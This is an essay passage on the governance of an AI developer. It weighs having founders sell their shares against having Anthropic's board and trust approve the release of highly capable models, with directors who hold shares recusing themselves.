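The founders could gradually sell their shares, put the money into diversified funds, and still control the company through their special voting share. But a company can't force owners to sell, and investors might take a large sale as a sign that the founders had lost confidence, so the price could fall before they finished selling. A government could make the sale a condition of a licence to build the most powerful models, but that might push founders towards countries without such a rule. Even a founder with no shares would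 want their life's work to succeed.

Changing what founders may decide is easier than changing what they own. Anthropic's board and trust must already approve a risk report, not just receive it, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other developers' models pose anyway. The company could require the same approval before every release of a highly capable model and have directors who hold shares recuse themselves. This would leave the decision to people with less to gain from it, but they would depend on the founders' staff for nearly everything they knew about the model.
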